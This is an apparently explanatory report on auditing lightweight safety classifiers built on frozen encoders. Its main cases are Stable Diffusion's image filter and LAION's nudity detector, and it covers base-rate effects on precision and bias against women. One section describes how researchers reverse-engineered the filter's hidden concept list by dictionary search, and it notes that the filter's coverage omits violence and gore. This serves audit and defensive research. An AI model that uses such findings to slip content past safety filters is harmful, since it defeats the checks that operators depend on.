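# Auditing lightweight content and safety classifiers built on frozen embedding models

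## How a small classifier on a frozen encoder works

Online platforms and AI companies screen large volumes of text and images for material such as hate speech, nudity and requests for help with a crime. Many of their filters have two parts. The first is an encoder, a large pretrained model that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second is a head, a much smaller classifier that converts those numbers into a score. The developer trains only the head. Engineers call the encoder frozen because its weights, the numerical settings from its original training, stay the same.

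The list of numbers, called an embedding, marks a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions, where inputs of similar meaning tend to lie close together. A typical text encoder splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each, averages the vectors and rescales the result to length 1. A language model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text, can also serve as embeddings. A head trained on activations is called a probe. Both designs appear in guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into an AI system or comes out of it.

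This kind of classifier is unusual to audit because its behaviour depends mostly on the encoder, which another organisation usually trained for another purpose. The head itself may have only a few hundred parameters.

### Three kinds of head

The simplest head compares the embedding z of an input with a stored reference vector c, for instance the embedding of a word the operator wants to block. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

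cos(z, c) = z·c / (|z| |c|)

The cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the head flags the input when it exceeds a threshold t. The operator needs only a list of concepts and a threshold for each, with no training examples. Stable Diffusion's image filter works this way.

Logistic regression replaces the stored vector with weights fitted to labelled examples. It multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

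p = sigmoid(w·z + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the harmful examples and close to 0 on the harmless ones. For example, an encoder with three dimensions might have a head with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. An input with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 2.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.8, which gives p = 0.69. One with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 − 1 = 0, which gives p = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the head flags the first input and passes the second. Only movement along w changes the score, so researchers speak of the "direction" that a linear head uses.

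When c and every embedding z have length 1, a cosine threshold is a linear classifier, because the rule "flag if c·z exceeds t" is the same as "flag if w·z + b exceeds 0" with w = c and b = −t. Its weights are not fitted to examples of harm.

A small multilayer network puts one or more layers between the embedding and the score. Each layer computes several weighted sums and passes them through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that both embeddings above are harmful and that the point halfway between them, (0.7, 0.7, 0), is harmless. No logistic regression can classify all three correctly, because its raw score at the midpoint is the average of its raw scores for the two harmful embeddings. A network with two hidden units, max(0, z₁ − z₂) and max(0, z₂ − z₁), can, because the units add up to 0.2 for each harmful embedding and to 0 for the harmless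 one.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this third kind that the Singapore government uses to moderate text. The head is a 3.2-megabyte network with 0.85 million parameters. It takes a 3,072-number embedding from an OpenAI encoder and returns scores for six categories of harm, plus an overall score for whether the text is safe or unsafe.

### From scores to decisions

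Two rates measure how well the head performs at the threshold the operator has chosen. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that the head flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

AUROC summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. F1, the metric moderation papers report most often, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

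A head with a high AUROC can still be a poor filter, mainly because harmful posts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts (0.1%) are harmful. A head with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 950 of these, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless posts. Only about 9% of the flagged posts are harmful (a precision of 950 / 10,940). Yet any head with those two rates has an AUROC of at least 0.94, because its true-positive rate stays at or above 95% as the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 100%.

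In general, if π is the share of harmful inputs,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies the formula to the example and to a measured case. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained a logistic regression on 384-number embeddings to catch harmful prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.984, with a true-positive rate of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, on data that were about half harmful.

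| Share of inputs that are harmful | Precision in the example (95% and 1%) | Precision at the rates of Ahmed and colleagues (94.7% and 5.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 66% |
| 1% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

Test sets seldom have a share of positives as low as in the lower rows. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Their own logistic regression, which uses records of tool use rather than embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack share of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A low share of positives can also reverse the choice between two filters. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that when AI-generated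 pictures make up 1% of a content stream, a single detector has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble with a false-positive rate 9.4 times as high has a precision of 13%.

A threshold set on one sample of harmless inputs may produce more false positives on another. An operator who will tolerate 5% false positives usually takes a sample of harmless inputs and picks the score that 5% of them exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did this for a logistic-regression probe on Meta's language model Llama-2, using curated instructions as the sample. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold gave 19.8% false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on traffic like the deployment's, and the true-positive rate separately for each family of attack.

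Ahmed and colleagues trained a tree-based head on the same embeddings. Of 60 harmful prompts disguised in the same way, it flagged none at its default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03. That is hard to reconcile with the head's reported 95% precision at 0.25, which implies that some harmless prompts scored at least 0.25. It is therefore unclear how many harmless prompts the lower threshold would flag.

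### Why operators choose small heads

Speed is one reason to build a classifier this way. In Reflex-Guard, the encoder has 33 million parameters and takes 35 milliseconds per prompt on a modest graphics processor, and the logistic regression adds less than 3 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a full language model that Meta adapted for safety classification. They took that figure from earlier work and did not run both systems on the same hardware, so the comparison suggests that Reflex-Guard is several times faster but doesn't give an exact ratio. Their finding that the embedding takes over 90% of the computing time is more reliable. An operator whose system already computes the embedding for another purpose can therefore add the filter with very little extra computation. Probes are attractive for the same reason, since they reuse the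 activations of a language model that is already running.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimate that a support vector machine, a linear classifier much like logistic regression, costs $0.17 per million requests on a rented ordinary processor. They estimate that a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a Google language model, costs $13.54 per million on a graphics processor. On jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules) from familiar sources, the two had almost the same F1, 0.964 and 0.974.

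Those figures overstate the case for the small classifier in two ways. Its inputs were word frequencies, so the $0.17 covers only the head, not an encoder. And when Majhi and colleagues tested on sources absent from the training data, every classifier of this cheap class scored an F1 below 0.43, while the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.795. Flagging everything in that test set would have scored 0.985. Word frequencies carry no information about words that never occurred in training. An encoder should reduce that weakness, since it was trained on far more words than the head's training set contains, but the size of the improvement has to be measured.

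The third advantage is that a head needs little labelled data and almost no time to train. Tan and colleagues used 26,207 texts for LionGuard 2. In a pilot comparison, they trained a head in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The head scored slightly higher on their own test set (F1 of 82.9 against 82.1, on a scale of 100), but the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored higher on a separate benchmark of Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore (89.8 against 85.8).

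The amount of labeled data a probe needs depends on the encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from seven Qwen2.5 language models. With the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), a probe needed 8,200 labels to close half the gap between chance and its best attainable error. With the largest (72 billion), it needed 240. Wu and Wei found that the words alone give away the label in many public safety datasets, which can make the number of labels needed look much smaller. On some public datasets, a probe performs near the ceiling after 32 labels. Wu and Wei built their own data from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

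### What the encoder leaves out

A head receives only the embedding, so two inputs with the same embedding get the same score from any head, however many labels the developer collects. In the worked example, the third coordinate was 0 for both inputs, so its weight of 0.5 had no effect. Suppose this coordinate could have recorded whether a writer uses a slur or quotes one to object to it. If the encoder outputs 0 there in both cases and the other coordinates are also the same, no head can distinguish the two cases.

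Tan and colleagues trained the same head design on embeddings from different encoders. On Tamil text, the head reached an F1 of 66.6 with OpenAI's encoder and 3.8 with one of Cohere's. The training data contained almost no purely Tamil text, so the head depended on the encoder to place Tamil sentences near their equivalents in other languages. The Cohere encoder did this badly, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.351 between English sentences and their Tamil translations. But similarity between translations is at best a rough guide to moderation performance, since OpenAI's encoder scored lower on it than two encoders that produced worse moderation classifiers.

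More labels do not remove the limit. Even with a million labels, Wu and Wei's probes had an error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.056 on the largest.

Inherited bias is an association in the encoder that changes the head's decisions about a group or subject. For example, if the encoder gives harmless sentences that mention a religion embeddings close to those of hostile sentences, the head may flag the harmless ones even though its training labels are fair.

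Conditional entanglement means that how the embedding encodes one property depends on the value of another, so no single direction measures the first property reliably. If anger raises a coordinate in formal prose and lowers it in slang, a logistic regression that relies on this coordinate will misclassify anger in one of the two.

### The questions an audit asks

A single score on a benchmark settles few of these matters, and auditors break the problem into narrower questions.

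- What does the head cover? Developers do not always publish the list, as with Stable Diffusion's image filter, and an overall score can conceal weak categories. Tan and colleagues compared seven moderation systems category by category and found scores of only 30% to 70%.
- Whom does it wrongly flag? The auditor compares false-positive rates across groups and subjects, and then tries to establish whether a gap comes from the encoder or from the head's training labels. LAION's nudity detector and toxicity classifiers on text embeddings both raise this question.
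- Does it work on new data? In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the auditor trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. Matched pairs, two inputs alike in topic and form of which only one is harmful, show whether the head separates harm from subject matter.
- Does it withstand adversaries? People who want to get past a filter adapt to it, so Anthropic and Google have put their activation classifiers through adversarial testing.
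- Does it survive a change of encoder? A head belongs to one encoder: for GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard*, the developers publish one head for an OpenAI encoder and two more for encoders from Google. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) both examine heads that stay fixed while the model beneath them changes.
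- What does it detect? The harmful training prompts for Reflex-Guard all came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so a head could have done well in training by telling the two sources apart. To find out what a head responds to, an auditor can intervene, changing part of an embedding and observing whether the output changes. The BlueDot puzzle, with its planted hidden feature, offers a case in which the right answer is known.

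## Stable Diffusion's image filter: recovering an undocumented list of concepts

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Version 1.4 came with a filter that checks each picture and replaces it with a black one if it looks sexually explicit. The filter's head uses cosine similarity, so 17 stored vectors and their thresholds fully define what it treats as harmful. The developers published the vectors and thresholds but not the words the vectors represent. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out those words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

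### How CLIP places images and captions in one space

The filter's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors have the same length. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe the training task as predicting which text belongs to which image. For a batch of N pairs, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then adjusts both networks to raise the N correct similarities relative to the others. The loss for image i is

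loss(i) = −log [ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ]

where Iᵢ is the embedding of the image, Tⱼ is the embedding of caption j, and τ is a small constant that sets how strongly the differences count. A second loss does the same for each caption across all the images.

After this training, the embedding of a dog photograph is closer to that of the text "a dog" than to that of "a bicycle". An image filter can therefore use the text embedding of a word such as "nude" as its stored vector.

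The loss only requires the right caption to score higher than the others in the batch, so even a good match can have a similarity far below 1. Zhang and colleagues report average similarities of about 0.21 to 0.28 between prompts and the pictures Stable Diffusion made from them. The filter's thresholds are therefore close to 0.2, and a difference of 0.01 can determine whether a user sees a picture.

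### The two-stage rule

The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* shows how the filter reaches a decision. (Hugging Face is the company whose software library distributes the filter.) The filter first passes the finished picture through CLIP's image network, which returns an embedding z of 768 numbers. It then compares z with three "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, an adjustment a changes from 0 to 0.01. Finally, the filter computes a score for each of the 17 concept vectors:

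score(i) = cos(z, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

where cᵢ is the stored vector and tᵢ its threshold. One positive score is enough to black out the picture. A special-care match thus lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, but it never blocks a picture by itself. (The pseudocode in the paper by Rando and colleagues has the two values of a the wrong way round, although its main text gives the rule correctly.)

The table covers three invented pictures, using the real thresholds for "young child" (0.22) and "nude" (0.19). All other similarities are well below their thresholds.

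| Picture | Similarity to "young child" | a | Similarity to "nude" | Score for "nude" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0 | 0.185 | −0.005 | shown |
| B | 0.230 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.005 | blocked |
| C | 0.230 | 0.01 | 0.150 | −0.030 | shown |

Pictures A and B are equally similar to "nude", but the filter blocks only the one that shows a child, because the presence of a child lowers the threshold. Picture C also shows a child but is not similar enough to "nude" to reach even the lower threshold.

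The filter's head consists of 17 linear classifiers, and a match on any one of them blocks the image. Adding a concept can catch more harmful images, but it can also add false positives and cannot remove any. Boykis (2022) pointed out that the thresholds rest on human judgement. An operator can make the filter stricter by raising the starting value of a, which may block more harmless images, according to a comment in the code. Because of a flaw in the code, a special-care match sets a to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01, so an operator who starts from 0.02 gets a more lenient filter for pictures of children than for other pictures.

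### Recovering the words

People can't read a phrase from its CLIP text embedding, but the same phrase always produces the same embedding. Rando and colleagues could therefore guess a word, embed it and compare the result with the stored vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the word. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack and use it to recover weak passwords from their scrambled form.

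The filter had so little documentation that Rando and colleagues first had to identify its version of CLIP from unmerged pull requests. They then assembled candidate concepts from the 10,000 most common English words, the names of large Reddit forums, a list of body parts and two lists of offensive words. Embedding them took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar.

CLIP gives similar phrases similar vectors, so a wrong guess can still be recognized as close to the right one. This makes the concepts easier to recover than passwords, because a good hash function gives no sign that a guess is close. When no single word matched exactly, Rando and colleagues looked at the ten closest and combined them by hand, which is how they found "explicit content".

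They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored vectors. They also matched two of the three special-care vectors ("young girl" and "young child"), and their best guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94.

After publishing the paper, Rando and colleagues learned that the list was in plain text in a settings file in the repository for *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, a trained nudity detector from the nonprofit LAION. The file confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing phrases. The third special-care phrase was "little girl", where they had guessed "small girl". One of the two missing concepts was an unclothed child, where they had guessed "naked person". Phrases with a similarity of 0.93 can therefore differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Stable Diffusion uses only three of the file's five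 special-care phrases, and Rando and colleagues could not explain why.

The dictionary search works because every stored vector is the embedding of a short phrase. It would not produce a comparable list for a trained head such as a logistic regression, because the fitted weights need not lie near the embedding of any phrase.

### What the list covers

All 17 concepts are sexual. They include general words such as "nude" and "sexual", names of body parts, and labels that websites put on adult material, such as "nsfw" (not safe for work) and "18+". None covers violence, gore, hate or self-harm. Rando and colleagues found in their own trials that the filter did not block violent or gory pictures, including violent pictures of children. The special-care vectors do not help, because they only make the check for sexual content stricter.

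Later measurements agree with the list. *Beyond the Safety Tax* reports how often Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced unsafe pictures with and without the filter. The last column gives the relative reduction, calculated from the other two.

| Category | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 65% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 22% |
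| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 11% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 4% |

These figures from *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) show a large effect only for the category on the list. Some of the smaller reductions may come from pictures that also contain nudity.

The filter detects sexual content, its own category, well compared with other classifiers of its generation. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images. On sexual content the filter had an F1 of 0.785, the best of the five conventional classifiers and not far below the 0.847 of GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model that costs about $20 per 1,000 images. But its F1 was lower on AI-generated images, which it was built to filter, than on real-world ones (0.727 against 0.833). *UnsafeBench* links such drops to differences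 in style and layout between AI-generated and real-world images. The benchmark's labels are only moderately reliable (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement between annotators), so small differences in F1 are weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

### Harmless pictures that the filter blocks

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none.

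The blocked pictures all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". Rando and colleagues conclude that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to "nsfw". This would be an unusually clear case of inherited bias, because the head has no training labels that could be unfair. The association has to come from the encoder, unless the Trump pictures differed from the others in some relevant way, such as how much skin they showed.

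The test used only 15 pictures, of which the filter blocked 8, so the 95% confidence interval for the true blocking rate runs from about 27% to 79%. Rando and colleagues used a single scene, don't give the number of attempts for the other names, and call their search for false positives non-exhaustive. The result is good evidence that the filter can treat one person differently, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens across people or subjects.

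Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) used the larger sample in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They ran the filter on existing photographs, all of which they treated as harmless. It flagged 520 of 11,106 web images of people (4.7%), 144 of 11,628 images of people from the research dataset MSCOCO (1.2%), and 131 of 11,685 images without people (1.1%). On the web images, the rate was 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men, while on MSCOCO the two rates were almost equal.

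Children had the highest rate of any age group, at 9.1% of 745 images, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64. Leu and colleagues note that many of the flagged children were babies in diapers or without clothes, but say the cause of the higher rate is unclear. The recovered list suggests a partial explanation for this filter, since recognising a child lowers every threshold and one of the 17 concepts is an unclothed child.

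The filter also flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture, recorded how the result changed, and found that the food itself triggered the filter. They suspected that some of the hidden concepts had shapes similar to these foods. This explanation is plausible because the list contains names of body parts.

How much these rates matter depends on how many explicit pictures an operator expects. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the filter missed 13.6% of a sample of 1,000 nude images. If 1% of pictures are nude and this miss rate holds, about 41% of the blocked pictures would be nude at the false-positive rate for MSCOCO, and about 16% at the rate for the web images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) does not use the filter in its evaluation because of the filter's high false-positive rate.

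### The argument over secrecy

When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this point but think the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweigh it.

Rando and colleagues base their case for documentation on the computer security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts. Developers who built Stable Diffusion into their own products couldn't know that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a filter for it. Outsiders couldn't help improve the list because they couldn't read it. A hidden list could also be used for censorship, since nobody can tell from a vector whether it represents pornography or a political symbol. The researchers recommend that developers publish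 their filters' known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones.

The Hugging Face user natolambert gave a different reason for the secrecy in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the public model card of Stable Diffusion v1.4, writing that the concepts "are intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". This reason is weaker than the one about explicit terms, because the reverse-engineering took a minute of computing and sexual images could get past the filter even when the user did not know the list.

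Developers can tell users what the filter covers without showing them the explicit terms. In the discussion of natolambert's change, another user asked for "at least broad hints" of what the filter detects besides nudity. One sentence saying that it looks only for nudity and sexual content would have answered the question.

The secrecy was also still causing confusion in 2024, when Leu and colleagues wrote that the 17 concepts had not been revealed, although Rando and colleagues had published them two years earlier. Stability AI argues in *Stable Safety* that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood", but with this filter they could read only the code and the vectors, not the list of concepts that the vectors represented.

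### The filter today and its successors

The filter is still available, and its Hugging Face page lists 100 hosted applications that use it. Bumblebee, a machine-learning library for the programming language Elixir, also supports it. The page's documentation, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published under the name CompVis by a research group at LMU Munich, remains mostly empty. The fields for the developer, licence, training data and test results all read "More information needed". The card includes OpenAI's warning that CLIP showed significant disparities by race and gender, but it has no list of concepts, thresholds or error rates. The hosting company DeepInfra's copy of the Stable Diffusion card still includes the sentence about intentionally hidden concepts.

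In recent evaluations, the filter reduced nudity, but less than newer methods did. Zhang and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images generated from four sets of prompts. The filter removed 71% to 75% of them. SafeGen, which changes the image generator itself, removed 93% to 99%, and Zhang and colleagues' own method removed 97% to nearly 100%.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers removed explicit images before training, did worse than the filter in two sets of tests. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced exposed body parts by only 48% to 66%, less than the filter on every set of prompts. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, 15% of its pictures for sexual prompts were unsafe, compared with 8% for version 1.4 with the filter. These results do not support Rando and colleagues' expectation that careful selection of training data would work much better than any output filter. But they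 cover only one attempt at data selection, and a more thorough one might do better.

The filter does worse when a test includes other kinds of harm. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 AI-generated images, from prompts that also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. The filter agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images. A classifier with heads trained on CLIP embeddings of AI-generated images agreed on 73.5%, and the moderation service Moderation API agreed on 89.2%. The gap between the first two suggests that CLIP embeddings contain information about harm that the filter's 17 stored vectors do not capture.

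*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* also tested the filter on 442 images, of which 205 showed nudity, violence or firearms. It reports a miss rate of 22.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.0% and an accuracy of 77.8%. These figures are inconsistent, since the two error rates imply an accuracy of about 89%. If the accuracy and the false-positive rate are right, the filter missed about 46% of the unsafe images.

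Developers now also use much larger models that take both images and text, such as Google's ShieldGemma 2 and Meta's Llama Guard 4. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) compares both with five human annotators on four sets of 1,000 pictures, each made with different safeguards. In the set where the annotators found 44.1% of the pictures unsafe, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 43.1% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 40.2%. In the safest set, the annotators found 13.1% unsafe, while the models flagged about 7%. These totals do not show whether the models and the annotators flagged the same pictures.

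Filters that cover more kinds of content still disagree with people about what is harmful. ShieldGemma 2 scores images for violence, sexual content and dangerous content. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested it on pictures that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful, and it rated 55.5% of them as safe in all three categories. It recognised violent pictures most easily and sexually explicit ones least easily, the reverse of what one would expect from Stable Diffusion's filter. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared an earlier version of ShieldGemma and a similar model, LlavaGuard, with raters from diverse demographic groups. Both models missed many pictures that those raters considered biased.

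## LAION's nudity detector: bias passed from encoder to dataset

Stable Diffusion's filter checks images after the model has made them. LAION's nudity detector is used much earlier, when developers choose the images a model will learn from. Both use the same version of CLIP, but the detector's head is a small network trained on labelled images, while the filter relies on 17 stored phrases. LAION ran the detector over the billions of image links in its public datasets, so its mistakes could affect which people appeared in the training data of many later models.

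### The network and its labels

The detector takes the 768-number CLIP embedding of an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means not safe for work. NVIDIA's documentation for its version of the detector, *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, lists four layers of weights, which turn the 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256, and finally the score. The layers have about 214,000 weights in total and take up less than 1 megabyte. With CLIP included, the detector takes up 888 megabytes, according to Leu and colleagues.

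Leu and colleagues put the training set at about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, a dataset of some five billion image links with captions. They note that LAION did not explain how it chose the images. LAION describes the training data as "not fully manually annotated" and warns developers not to use them for testing. It does not document where the labels that were not manual came from. If another classifier supplied them, the head will have learned some of that classifier's errors.

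LAION also provides a separate hand-labelled test set, but the documentation gives no accuracy figure for it. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the detector, trained on 242,000 images, did no better on sexual content than Stable Diffusion's filter, which uses 17 phrases with thresholds.

### One score, two very different cut-offs

LAION published the detector's scores with the links in LAION-5B and let each developer choose a cutoff, rather than using the detector to remove images. Producing the scores took little compute because the head needs only the stored embeddings, not the images.

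Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, only on images that the detector scored below 0.1. This excluded even images that the detector rated as 85% likely to be safe. Users soon complained that the model was worse at drawing people. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had removed many pictures of people, and it relaxed the cut-off for version 2.1, which came out a few weeks later. To make version 2.1, it trained 2.0 for 55,000 more steps at the old cut-off and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98, which excludes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly explicit.

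The change restored many harmless pictures, but it also let in every explicit picture with a score between 0.1 and 0.98. That may be one reason version 2.1 still produced a lot of nudity in the tests described above.

A cut-off of 0.1 gives users little protection against bias in the detector. If harmless pictures of one group tend to score 0.2 and those of another 0.02, a cut-off of 0.98 treats the groups alike, but a cut-off of 0.1 removes most pictures of the first group and keeps most of the second. The detector is still in use, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documentation offers it to developers who want to clean their own image datasets.

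### Whom the detector wrongly flags

Leu and colleagues measured false positives for LAION's detector on the same photographs they used for Stable Diffusion's filter, with a threshold of 0.7. The detector flagged one of the pictures without people, 249 of the MSCOCO pictures of people (2.1%) and 834 of the web pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions, or GCC (7.5%). So it almost never mistakes an object or a landscape for nudity, and nearly all of its false positives are pictures of people.

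Most of the people the detector flagged were women. On GCC, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. The flagged women were mostly playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity.

These two rates imply about 795 flagged pictures, 39 fewer than the reported total. Even if all 39 were pictures of men, the rate for men would be only 1.2%.

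Filtering this collection at 0.7 would reduce the share of pictures showing women from 36% to 32%. Stability AI's cut-off of 0.1 could only increase the loss. Leu and colleagues point out that image datasets already contain more men than women, and that models trained on unbalanced data can exaggerate the imbalance.

Leu and colleagues also tested LAION's detector by covering parts of each picture, and the part that affected the score was nearly always a face, usually a woman's. In one picture, a woman stood beside a man who was wearing much less, and the score depended mainly on her face. Bare skin seemed to matter less than it did for the other classifiers. These are selected examples rather than a count, but they fit the false-positive rates well.

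The differences by age and skin tone are smaller. The detector flagged 12.3% of the GCC pictures of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64, and 1.2% of children. It flagged none of the 223 pictures of older people, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. (The text of the paper says that children had the highest rate for this detector, but the paper's own table shows otherwise.)

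Among the GCC pictures, the detector flagged 8.4% of those showing lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of the 1,048 showing darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the first group was eight times as large. The second figure is less precise, but the true rate is still likely to be between 1% and 3%, so chance does not explain the gap. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the share of women or the type of scene.

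A low false-positive rate for a group doesn't necessarily mean that a detector works well for that group. If the detector gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people, explicit ones included, it will wrongly flag fewer of them but also miss more of the explicit ones. Leu and colleagues could not check for this because they had no reliable, labeled collection of explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material.

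### Does the bias come from CLIP or from the labels?

Comparing the three classifiers in the audit gives a partial answer. Two use the same frozen CLIP encoder. The third, NSFW-CNN, does not use CLIP; its developers trained the whole network on images scraped from the web.

| Classifier | Uses CLIP | Trained on labelled images | GCC: women / men flagged | MSCOCO: women / men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
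| LAION's detector | yes | yes | 18.5% / 0.7% | 5.1% / 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | yes | no | 5.5% / 4.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | no | yes | 1.2% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% |

Stable Diffusion's filter also uses CLIP but flags women and men at similar rates, which suggests that CLIP alone does not cause the gap. The two classifiers trained on labelled images both flag women several times as often as men, and one of them does not use CLIP, which suggests that the training images contribute to the gap. If most of the explicit examples showed women, a classifier could lower its training error by treating a woman's face as a sign of nudity.

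Thresholds complicate the comparison because the ratio between two groups' false-positive rates tends to grow when a classifier's threshold is set to flag fewer images. That could explain some of the gap in NSFW-CNN, which flags very little, but not the difference between the two CLIP classifiers, since LAION's detector flags more pictures of people than Stable Diffusion's filter does and still has a much larger ratio.

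CLIP is itself biased. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Trained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models trained with CLIP's method. Its design comes from psychology, where objectification means treating a person as a body without thoughts or feelings. In one experiment, which used standardized photographs, the models associated words for emotions more strongly with fully clothed women than with partly clothed women. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations for anger and more than 0.5 for sadness, which psychologists would call a large and a medium effect. In another experiment, pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives were closer to sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same professions.

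So the embeddings already contain a link between women and sexual content, and the labels probably determine how heavily the head relies on it. Stable Diffusion's filter has little room to learn such reliance, because its developers fixed the 17 directions in advance. Retraining LAION's head on the same embeddings, with equal numbers of men and women among both the explicit and the harmless examples, would test this directly. The labels would be the main cause if the gap closed, and CLIP would be the main cause if much of the gap remained.

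### Filtering by caption is a different mechanism

Developers also use CLIP to filter out image-caption pairs that match poorly. Captions from the web are often useless, so developers compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption and discard the pairs that score too low, whereas a nudity detector discards images with high scores. The caption filter uses no trained head and no list of forbidden concepts.

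The two filters make different mistakes. A picture of a woman eating lunch, captioned "woman eating lunch", should pass the caption filter easily, but LAION's detector might flag it. A wedding photograph captioned with only the couple's names might fail the caption filter but get a harmless score from the detector. An explicit picture with an accurate caption passes the caption filter easily.

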